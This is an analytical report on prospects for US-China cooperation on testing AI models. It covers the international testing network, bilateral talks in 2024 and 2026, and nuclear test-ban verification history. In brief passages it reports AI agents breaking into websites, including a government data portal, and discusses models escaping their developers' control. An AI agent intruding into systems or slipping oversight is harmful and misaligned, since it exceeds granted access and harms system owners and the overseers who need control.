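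Three members of the network, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office, ran the cyber half of the exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models hacking puzzles from two public collections, one with 40 professional-level puzzles and one with 79 others. All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit on how much text the model could process, and then each varied some of the settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

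The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than anything else. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. One model ran into the text limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder collection, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model had been generating text that didn't help solve the puzzles.

One model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but failed them in others. An inspector who gave it one attempt at each could have judged it harmless or dangerous on those puzzles, depending on luck. A treaty with a threshold for hacking ability would therefore need to specify how many attempts a model gets and whether one success is enough. The institutes found that their uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, which could help treaty drafters choose a number.

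Chinese testers can read all this because the members published it, but they did not take part in the debates behind it. The institutes had to settle whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and which parts of a computer program to translate. People who have worked through such questions together can settle the next ones faster, and China would have to start that process from the beginning.

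Membership would not have given China access to American companies' unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advised the network against arranging such access for all its members, because companies prefer to deal with individual institutes and some members have weaker security. The American institute has its own agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Chinese membership would therefore have been a fairly modest step for both China and the other members.

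### Nobody invited China

The simplest explanation for China's absence is that the organisers did not invite it. Elmgren and Guest state this about the San Francisco meeting but do not give a source. Three months later, however, DigiChina listed a deliberate attempt to build a club of "like-minded" partners as one possibility among several and concluded that the "back story remains unclear".

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Elmgren and Guest report that Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said two months before the meeting that her side had not yet decided which scientists would attend. She was referring to individuals, not a Chinese delegation, and individual Chinese experts did attend some sessions. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley, where the meetings were less technical.

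Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit China, and suggested two compromises. China could become an associate member, with a place in working groups but no vote. Or the network could leave out the Chinese government and admit particular scientists or institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the government think tank CAICT, as observers. Britain had made a similar compromise at Bletchley, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

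No public statement shows that the members adopted either idea or offered China any other status, and Beijing has not publicly asked for one. The evidence that China was excluded is therefore fairly good for November 2024 but weaker for the two years since, when it consists mostly of the lack of public statements. The American wish to "counter authoritarian influence" makes a private invitation during 2026 unlikely, but governments sometimes hold talks they don't announce.

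### China had no institute to send

The network is made up of institutes and similar government offices, and in November 2024 China had not named one. DigiChina judged that this "at least in part" kept China from joining. On this account, the obstacle was bureaucratic, because several Chinese bodies were competing to become the national institute and China had not chosen one when the network started.

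The main difficulty for this explanation is that Kenya and Australia were invited although neither had an AI safety institute in November 2024, as Elmgren and Guest note. The European Union's representative, the AI Office, is mainly a regulator and does little research. The organisers could evidently be flexible about what counted as an institute when they wanted a country to take part.

The explanation has also become less convincing over time. China has had CnAISDA since February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment saw it as an opportunity for foreigners to work with China on safety, but seventeen months later the network still had the same ten members.

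CnAISDA has no testers of its own, but CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belong to it, do test models, so it could contribute to a network now devoted to measurement. The network also found useful work for members with small programmes, such as Kenya's fraud tasks.

Beijing may even have held back from creating an institute because it expected to be excluded and feared embarrassment. Bureaucratic delay would then be only part of the explanation, and the members' attitude to China would have mattered before anyone sent invitations.

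### China prefers organisations it can shape

The remaining explanation is that China chose not to join. China often says that the United Nations should lead on AI, and it may see little reason to accept membership rules written by Britain and America. If this is right, China would have stayed out even if invited.

The strongest evidence is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the organisation will be based in Shanghai, help developing countries build, use and govern AI, and discuss "appropriate forms of cooperation" with other international organisations. It will also be open to all countries, whereas the testing network's members have never said who may join.

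The founders have not given the new organisation a testing role, however. The chair's statement describes no tests, inspections or shared evaluations for it to carry out. In the same statement, the chair asks leading companies to put "necessary guardrails" on their models and wants countries to recognise each other's standards, but these are the conference's wishes, not duties of the organisation.

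*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among experts a few days after the signing. Speakers noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The discussion was Western-organised, and Beijing would no doubt disagree. But the shortage of African members is awkward for an organisation meant to serve developing countries, and Kenya, for example, was already in the other network.

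A smaller Chinese project is closer to what the testing network does. In July 2026, the same month as the network's meeting in Seoul, CAICT launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely, at a UN telecommunications summit in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their testing skills and benchmarks. Whether the initiative gives China a testing group of its own to lead depends on how many foreign institutes join.

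These projects show that China, like most large countries, likes to lead organisations, but not that it would refuse to join one led by others. Elmgren and Guest found in 2024 that China talked about the UN but in practice had "a clear preference" for keeping a seat in smaller Western-led groups. Its delegates went to Bletchley and Seoul, and CnAISDA announced itself at a summit in Paris. Li proposed the Shanghai organisation eight months after the network had started without China, so the proposal may have been partly a response to being left out.

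The three explanations are compatible. For 2024, the lack of an invitation is the best supported, with China's disorganisation as a contributing cause. By late 2026 China had a counterpart institute and an international organisation of its own, so disorganisation explains less of its absence than before, and its preference for its own venues may explain more. The strength of that preference can be tested only by inviting China to join.

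### Contacts with individual members

Some members have dealt with Chinese testers outside the network. The British institute met Zeng Yi's Beijing institute in October 2024, a month before the network met in San Francisco. Singapore brought Chinese and Western researchers together to write the Singapore Consensus. Delegates from four member countries attended CnAISDA's evening event on evaluation in July 2026.

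Both sides have therefore been willing to talk, at least when the meeting was small and they had little to lose. The Chinese institutions could have protested their exclusion by ignoring the British and Singaporeans, but they did not. This is weak evidence that Beijing is open to some contact with foreign testers. It is weaker evidence that the two sides would run a joint test and share results that might embarrass them.

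American trade policy makes it harder to work with one member of CnAISDA, the Beijing Academy of AI, which the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in March 2025. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence. The list does not forbid conversation, and published research and freely available test software mostly fall outside the rules. But a joint test may involve unpublished tools or data, and a foreign institute's lawyers may well advise it to choose another partner.

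The American testing institute is part of the Commerce Department, which has blacklisted one of CnAISDA's member organisations. If the network invited CnAISDA, American officials would be working with a body that includes that organisation. This is a practical obstacle to admitting CnAISDA as a whole, so observer status for a single institution might be easier to arrange.

CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are the obvious candidates for meetings with foreign testing institutes. Elmgren and Guest thought that staff from either could provide fairly authoritative information about Chinese evaluations, such as how to measure whether a model helps beginners make biological weapons. For discussions of standards, they recommended the committee TC260. Foreign testers can learn much of what they want to know from such meetings without admitting a Chinese organization to the network. This is convenient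 for the testers, but it gives observers less evidence about the prospects for a binding agreement.

### What an invitation would show

China's absence from the international testing network is evidence of unwillingness only if China could have joined. If the members never invited it, China would have been absent whether its leaders supported or opposed binding rules, and its absence would largely reflect other governments' decisions rather than a Chinese refusal.

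Membership would not settle the question either. The United States helped to found the network and is still reluctant to accept new rules.

A Chinese refusal to join the network would be informative, but how informative would depend on the terms offered. If Britain, as coordinator, offered China full membership on the same terms as Japan and Beijing declined, that would support the view that China wants to join only organisations it can shape. It would also lower the chances of a testing agreement whose methods came mostly from the network. If Britain offered only observer status, Beijing might decline out of pride, so a refusal would be much weaker evidence.

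If China accepted, its later actions would matter more than its signature. It could gain some prestige by sending a diplomat to the annual meeting while committing to almost nothing. It would show more by letting CAICT run part of a joint test, explain its methods to American colleagues and publish results about Chinese models even when Chinese companies disliked those results. Even that would be only moderate evidence, because several members already do roughly the same without any treaty.

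An invitation for China to join the network would be evidence about the United States, because Britain could hardly bring China in without American consent. The United States helped found the network and uses it to counter authoritarian influence. Since a binding agreement needs both countries, the invitation would be useful evidence for a forecaster even before China responded.

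## Government talks between China and the United States on model testing

Chinese and US officials can compare tests directly, without going through the network. The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024, then held no more for about two years. So far, they have announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no exchange of test results.

### Geneva, May 2024

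Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first talks at their meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission.

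Chhabra and Center worked on technology, while Yang managed relations with the United States. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and complained that China was misusing it. The Chinese complained about American restrictions, which include export controls on advanced chips, and argued that the United Nations should have a leading role.

Before the Geneva meeting, American officials said that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation and that they were not seeking technical collaboration, which ruled out a joint test. The lack of progress on testing there is weak evidence of what China would have accepted, because the United States did not offer joint testing.

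The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025. The understanding on nuclear weapons that he and Xi reached in November 2024 did not require either country to test a model.

### The talks resume in 2026

The next opportunity for talks came at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking," according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). The two governments planned a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and American banks were hurrying to repair their systems.

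Bessent said that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into its approach and then spread them to the world, AsiaOne reported. Because he did not describe the protocol as an exchange between equals, it is hard to see why Beijing would accept American testing methods on his terms, even if it thought them good.

A few days before the preparatory talks in September, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing risks the two countries shared (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). He met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The talks produced the idea of a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.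 Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

China treated the meeting as part of its trade talks. The commerce ministry's summary of that round, reported by Global Times, covers tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade deal. Only one sentence is about the AI dialogue. It describes the dialogue as the first under the trade mechanism, which is accurate but leaves out the earlier AI talks in Geneva.

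Scott Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, so the AI dialogue doesn't depend on arranging separate meetings, and both men have access to their presidents. But neither runs a testing institute or an agency that writes AI rules. Their agenda also includes chips and tariffs, so either side could withhold cooperation on safety to get something it wants on trade.

### One agreement under two names

Trump and Xi approved the plan at their summit in Washington, and the White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry called these the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and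 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI" in its own account.

This probably reflects Trump's taste more than a disagreement. It does no harm in a press release, but it would matter in a treaty. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, so a company could argue that a rule on superintelligence did not apply to the models it sells today.

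The lack of definitions is a bigger problem. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident was meant or what a warning would contain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a case where such a line might help. OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche wrote that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

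A commentary linked to Chinese state television went further into these details than either government did. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), a person involved on the Chinese side of the talks explains that time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary then suggests what these could be:

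- a common scale for grading AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Consequences for failing to report would bring the channel closer to a binding obligation. But the list is a commentator's, and it doesn't commit Beijing even if he had spoken to someone on the negotiating side. It also leaves out testing models before release, which Bessent mentioned next.

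By mid-November the channel was still not working. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Bessent's statement on testing

On 10 November 2026 Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. According to his prepared remarks, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models ahead of release, and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

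The promise of a channel was firmer than the promise of an exchange on testing. The governments had agreed on the channel in September and had each announced it. Neither announcement appears to have included the exchange on testing, which Bessent said only that he *expected*. On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce", as IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reported. Rubio did not contradict Bessent, but his answer makes it unlikely that Bessent was referring to a finished plan for testing.

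Sharing "best practices", in Bessent's words, could also mean exchanging only public documents, since the testing network publishes its guidance and Chinese laboratories publish their risk frameworks. Sharing unpublished methods, such as how evaluators get a model to show its full hacking ability, would be more useful, but those methods are sensitive because they could also help someone misuse the model.

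The two countries may mean different things by testing before release. American evaluators look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, under voluntary agreements with developers. Chinese regulators already require checks on many public chatbots before launch, but mostly for forbidden content. Each side could therefore begin an exchange by describing tests that the other has little use for.

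Still, the statement is new. The Americans had ruled out technical collaboration in Geneva, but two and a half years later their chief negotiator volunteered testing as a subject. This is evidence about the US government's position at least as much as about China's.

### Did the November round take place?

It is not clear whether the Chinese and US governments held their planned meeting on AI. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") that they had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. Their teams had discussed the agenda, topics and attendees, partly online. UDN appears to be the only outlet to have given that date, and by early December there was no public report that the meeting had taken place. No participant list or outcome is known, and there is no evidence that a testing body from either country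 attended.

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what should it discuss next?"), a comment article of 24 November, gives slight evidence about the timing. It still describes the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Its author, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two countries now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. He would be unlikely to call this the next subject if the leaders had settled it in Shenzhen five days earlier.

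Neither side has announced any outcome on testing from the Shenzhen summit. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on what Bessent told CNBC after his return mentions neither testing nor the incident channel.

The two governments may have met quietly on 27 November, or postponed the meeting. They may also have decided that the talks in Shenzhen were enough, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. UDN reports a fourth-quarter deadline, which is looser than the one the governments announced, so a December meeting might not break their promise. Diplomatic meetings are delayed for many reasons, so a delay of a few weeks should lower a forecast of a binding agreement very little. If there were still no news of a meeting by spring, that would be harder to explain as an ordinary delay.

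### Does Beijing negotiate in good faith?

A government negotiates in good faith if it is willing to make and keep an agreement on acceptable terms. It may instead hold talks to look responsible, learn how the other side works, or win concessions on something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith without pressure. The obvious source of pressure is American control over advanced chips.

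There is good support for his view. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used a meeting about AI risk to attack export controls. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI helps to manage risks"), answered Bessent's November speech by accusing Washington of contradicting itself when it calls for cooperation while restricting exports. A country that is behind can also gain from talks without signing anything. It may learn how American testers work, or persuade the leading country to slow down while it catches up. Bessent has said that Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because the United States is ahead.

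Studies from the Carnegie Endowment only partly support McGuire's suspicion. Sheehan and Singer found that China wrote the second version of its safety framework mainly for its own officials and developers. If Beijing only pretended to care about loss of control to win concessions from Washington, it would have little reason to include the subject in technical guidance for Chinese companies. But Carnegie also explains that the government backed CnAISDA to gain a part in the global conversation, which is much closer to what McGuire suspects. Beijing may well be sincere about the risks and still see no need to bind itself.

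Chinese experts tend to separate safety rules from limits on development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, put development first at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on Chinese opposition to calls for a slowdown. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports have not stopped progress. Xue Lan of Tsinghua accepted that AI systems had begun to help improve themselves, but he also opposed slowing development. All three favoured safety cooperation with the United States.

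If these men's views reflect official thinking, Beijing would be more likely to accept a duty to test models or report incidents than a cap on computing power. But experts can be more willing to make concessions than their government, and nobody at the forum was negotiating.

The record can't settle the dispute, because the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. The Geneva meeting and the September agreement both took place under this pressure, and there is no recent period without it for comparison. The pressure has varied, but that provides little evidence because the two sides kept talking both when it eased and when it increased. Washington reportedly cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips at the time of the May summit. It tightened controls again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's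 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the threats to the détente.

Pressure can also make an honest negotiator look dishonest. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Five of the nine, including Britain and Japan, also belong to the testing network. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive" groupings. If Beijing now rejects testing methods from these countries, McGuire could call it bad faith, while a Chinese official could say the methods come from a hostile group.

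Washington is open to the same suspicion. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests he relies on it more than on any agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead leaves him freer to allow talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

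A better test of McGuire's view would be whether China takes part in an exchange on testing without asking for chips in return. The view would look weaker if China did, and stronger if Chinese negotiators tied every technical step to export controls. Even then, they might only be bargaining hard for an agreement they would keep.

### Details that carry information

Official summaries of these talks are nearly useless to a forecaster. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", but governments use such words whether or not talks achieve anything. Less quotable details of the talks are more informative, because a government that only wanted to be seen talking would not bother with them.

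One such detail is who attends. Ministers can agree that testing is important, but they can't settle how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task or which tools it may use. If the American institute and the Chinese think tank CAICT both sent evaluators, the governments would probably have technical work for them to do. Rubio's phrase "at a technical level" doesn't establish that evaluators would attend, since diplomats often use it for any meeting below the level of ministers. Sending two engineers to a meeting takes little effort, so their presence would be only modest evidence of such work.

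We would learn more about China from which body it chose as its contact. Lim and Kok report that experts see designated communication protocols as a realistic area for cooperation despite the mistrust. Each side would then need someone to respond on its behalf. China could choose CnAISDA, but it has no authority over developers. If Beijing named the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry instead, warnings would reach people who could order a company to act, and China would have begun to settle which of its agencies is in charge. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The regular talks they recommend would be easier to establish between permanent offices than between busy politicians.

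A shared threshold for incidents would require each government to reveal more of what it could otherwise keep secret, and how much more depends on the wording. Suppose each government had to warn the other within 24 hours if one of its companies' models broke into a computer in the other country. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian portal would not qualify, and neither government would have to admit to problems at home. If the rule instead covered any model that escapes its developer's control, wherever it goes, the United States would have had to report OpenAI's agents to Beijing, and China would have to report similar failures at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

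Exchanged test results would be the most informative evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union compared measurements of nuclear explosions before they ratified limits on them, so rivals can do this kind of work without first trusting each other. The American institute could send CAICT its full logs for Kimi K3, the Chinese model it tested in July, and CAICT could repeat the test and send back its own logs. That would be a modest start, since the model is already public. Sharing a bad result about one of its own companies' models before release would be a much bigger step for either side. A side that shared false results would also risk being caught, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the other side can run the same test and compare the scores.

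## Whether technical cooperation came before earlier treaties

The history of three nuclear testing treaties is more complicated than scientists solving the measurement problem and governments then signing. Technical cooperation might be expected to come first, because governments can't enforce a limit on something they can't measure. Nuclear testing is the best case for checking this, because American and Soviet scientists worked on detecting each other's explosions, on and off, from 1958 until the end of the Cold War. Two of the treaties came into force after this work began, and the third still hasn't after thirty years.

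### Geneva, 1958, and the partial test ban

By the mid-1950s many people were afraid of radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and discuss controls later. The United States wanted controls first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret, while the Soviets feared that inspectors would be spies.

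President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that experts study whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. His *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R* (1958) described the talks as "without commitment" on a halt to testing. But according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet Union saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the United States wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

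The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent government delegations, as did the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. Most delegates were scientists. The Soviet team also included a high-ranking diplomat, while the US State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and the experts had data from only one such explosion. The only accepted way to tell the two apart was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards, so every distant station should record an upward movement, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. American physicists calculated that identifying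 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Both sides accepted a British suggestion of 160 to 170 stations and about ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of at least five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower (1958) called effective supervision of a test ban "technically possible" and proposed formal negotiations, which opened ten weeks later. Up to this point, joint technical work had led to political talks, as optimists would expect.

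Further research then made agreement harder. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that new underground tests in Nevada showed the Geneva network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the correct number was about zero. Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money finding ways to cheat.

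The negotiators spent years arguing about how many suspicious tremors foreigners could inspect on Soviet soil. The United States lowered its demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more flexible. On 2 July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set aside the question of underground tests and offered to ban all others. The final talks took ten days, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The treaty came into force on 10 October 1963, a little over five years after the experts first met.

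The treaty has no verification clause, so each country relies on its own instruments to monitor compliance. It leaves out underground tests, which the experts had found hardest to detect. The conference shaped the result in that the governments mostly banned tests the experts had found easy to detect. But the governments wanted the treaty enough to accept a gap in monitoring, and they also banned tests in outer space, which an American panel had warned in 1962 would be difficult to detect.

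Monitoring underground tests had been a real scientific problem, but no complete test ban followed for decades after it was solved. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor these tests to the standard Washington had wanted when it negotiated the 1963 treaty. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests after that treaty.

Western delegates learned more from how the Soviets behaved at the conference than from the fact that they attended. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for a CIA journal, lists three political concessions: the Soviets accepted flights over their territory with foreign observers on board, agreed to 15 to 20 monitoring posts inside the Soviet Union, and agreed in principle to inspection. Western delegates who had suspected a trap changed their minds. But Moscow still wanted a veto over each inspection,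 and this disagreement continued for five years after the conference.

Unofficial talks also gave the negotiators new ideas. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, a private meeting much like the International Dialogues on AI Safety, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic recorders, or "black boxes", to replace some foreign monitors. Within months the Soviet government proposed three sites for them. The two sides exchanged data on possible sites, but the idea brought them no closer on how much access to allow. The Americans wanted at least seven boxes, and the Soviets would not accept more than three.

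### The Group of Scientific Experts

On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring (Conference on Disarmament progress report, 1991). Governments sent the members, most of them seismologists, to design and test a system for sharing earthquake and explosion data while diplomats decided whether to have a treaty that would need monitoring.

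The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and started a third in 1995. In the third, more than 200 monitoring stations sent data to a single centre, which had listed over 99,000 events by February 2000. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, say this work provided the basis for the treaty's monitoring system. All three worked for the Norwegian institute that helped to build the system, and Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for twenty years, so they are not neutral. But the negotiators did adopt much of the group's design.

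For most of those twenty years, the group's work was a poor guide to whether a treaty was coming. President Jimmy Carter started talks on a complete test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, cancelled them, but the seismologists kept working. A forecaster who saw them at work in 1976 or 1984 and predicted a treaty within ten years would have been wrong.

The politics then changed as the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium the next year, and the US Congress imposed one in 1992. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, countries meeting in 1995 to extend the nuclear non-proliferation treaty set 1996 as the deadline. Ringdal and colleagues write of a "window of political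 opportunity". Having a tested design for the seismic network probably helped the diplomats finish while that opportunity lasted. Without it, they might well have missed the deadline or settled for weaker monitoring.

Even so, the negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

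Poor monitoring does not explain the treaty's failure to enter into force. The treaty's monitoring network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, and by late 2021 the treaty organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities. Ringdal and colleagues say the treaty has established an international norm against testing. Testing did become rare after 1996, though several countries had already stopped. A country that signs a treaty is generally expected not to defeat its purpose. This expectation is much weaker than the obligations China and the United States would accept in a binding agreement on AI, so for the forecast this case is a failure, or at best half a success.

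### The explosions of 1988

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. This is probably the closest historical counterpart to a joint test of AI models. It also had the shortest wait for a binding result, a little over two years, but President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already signed the treaty on 3 July 1974.

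The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The two countries' foreign ministers had agreed in March 1974 to seek some limit. An American team then flew to Moscow for "a few days" of "technical discussions" and had a treaty five weeks later. Ifft, the delegation's deputy head, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that describing the talks so modestly may have kept the bureaucracy from getting too excited. He recalls scientists from both sides going up to the blackboard during formal meetings to argue their case. Their leaders had already told them what to aim for, and a summit in July gave them a deadline.

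Ratification was much slower. Seismologists need to know what kind of rock surrounded a distant explosion to estimate its size. The two sides had agreed to exchange this information, along with the true sizes of some past tests, but only once they ratified the treaty. Without this data, American estimates of Soviet tests were uncertain, so when newspaper columnists reported leaks that the Soviets were cheating, the scientists couldn't rule it out. The accusations made ratification harder, which delayed the data that might have settled them. British seismologists got lower estimates because they allowed for the hard rock at the Soviet site, and the Americans eventually accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

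The treaty's drafters had foreseen some of the difficulty, and the governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. From 1976, both promised to observe the limit while they waited to ratify the treaty. That promise went unverified for years, although both governments agreed that verification was essential.

In 1986 Reagan offered to negotiate further limits if the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would help fix the verification problem. Talks resumed in November 1987, and the two governments agreed to the joint experiment the following month, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories had come to Geneva at their governments' request to help diplomats with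 a dispute that was holding up ratification.

The Soviets measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The experiment was partly meant to show the Soviets a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels upwards, and the wave's speed indicates the size of the explosion. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and said that the results should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

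The experiment worked. Ifft credits it with making both sides more confident that they could verify the limit. According to Atomic Archive, the presidents signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990. The treaty came into force on 11 December, after a sixteen-year wait. But the two countries soon stopped testing, so the treaty's elaborate measurements were useful for less than two years. The Soviets monitored two American explosions under the treaty, and the Americans never monitored a Soviet one.

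### Two efforts that produced no treaty

The history of biological weapons is less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspection system. In 1991 its members asked government experts to study ways of checking compliance. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including declarations, laboratory visits and sample testing. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help.

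Governments took the VEREX expert group's work seriously enough to start negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, and by 2001 they had a long draft. In July of that year the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no such protocol. VEREX got further than many expert groups, since it led to six years of formal negotiation, but opposition from one powerful country was enough to end the talks.

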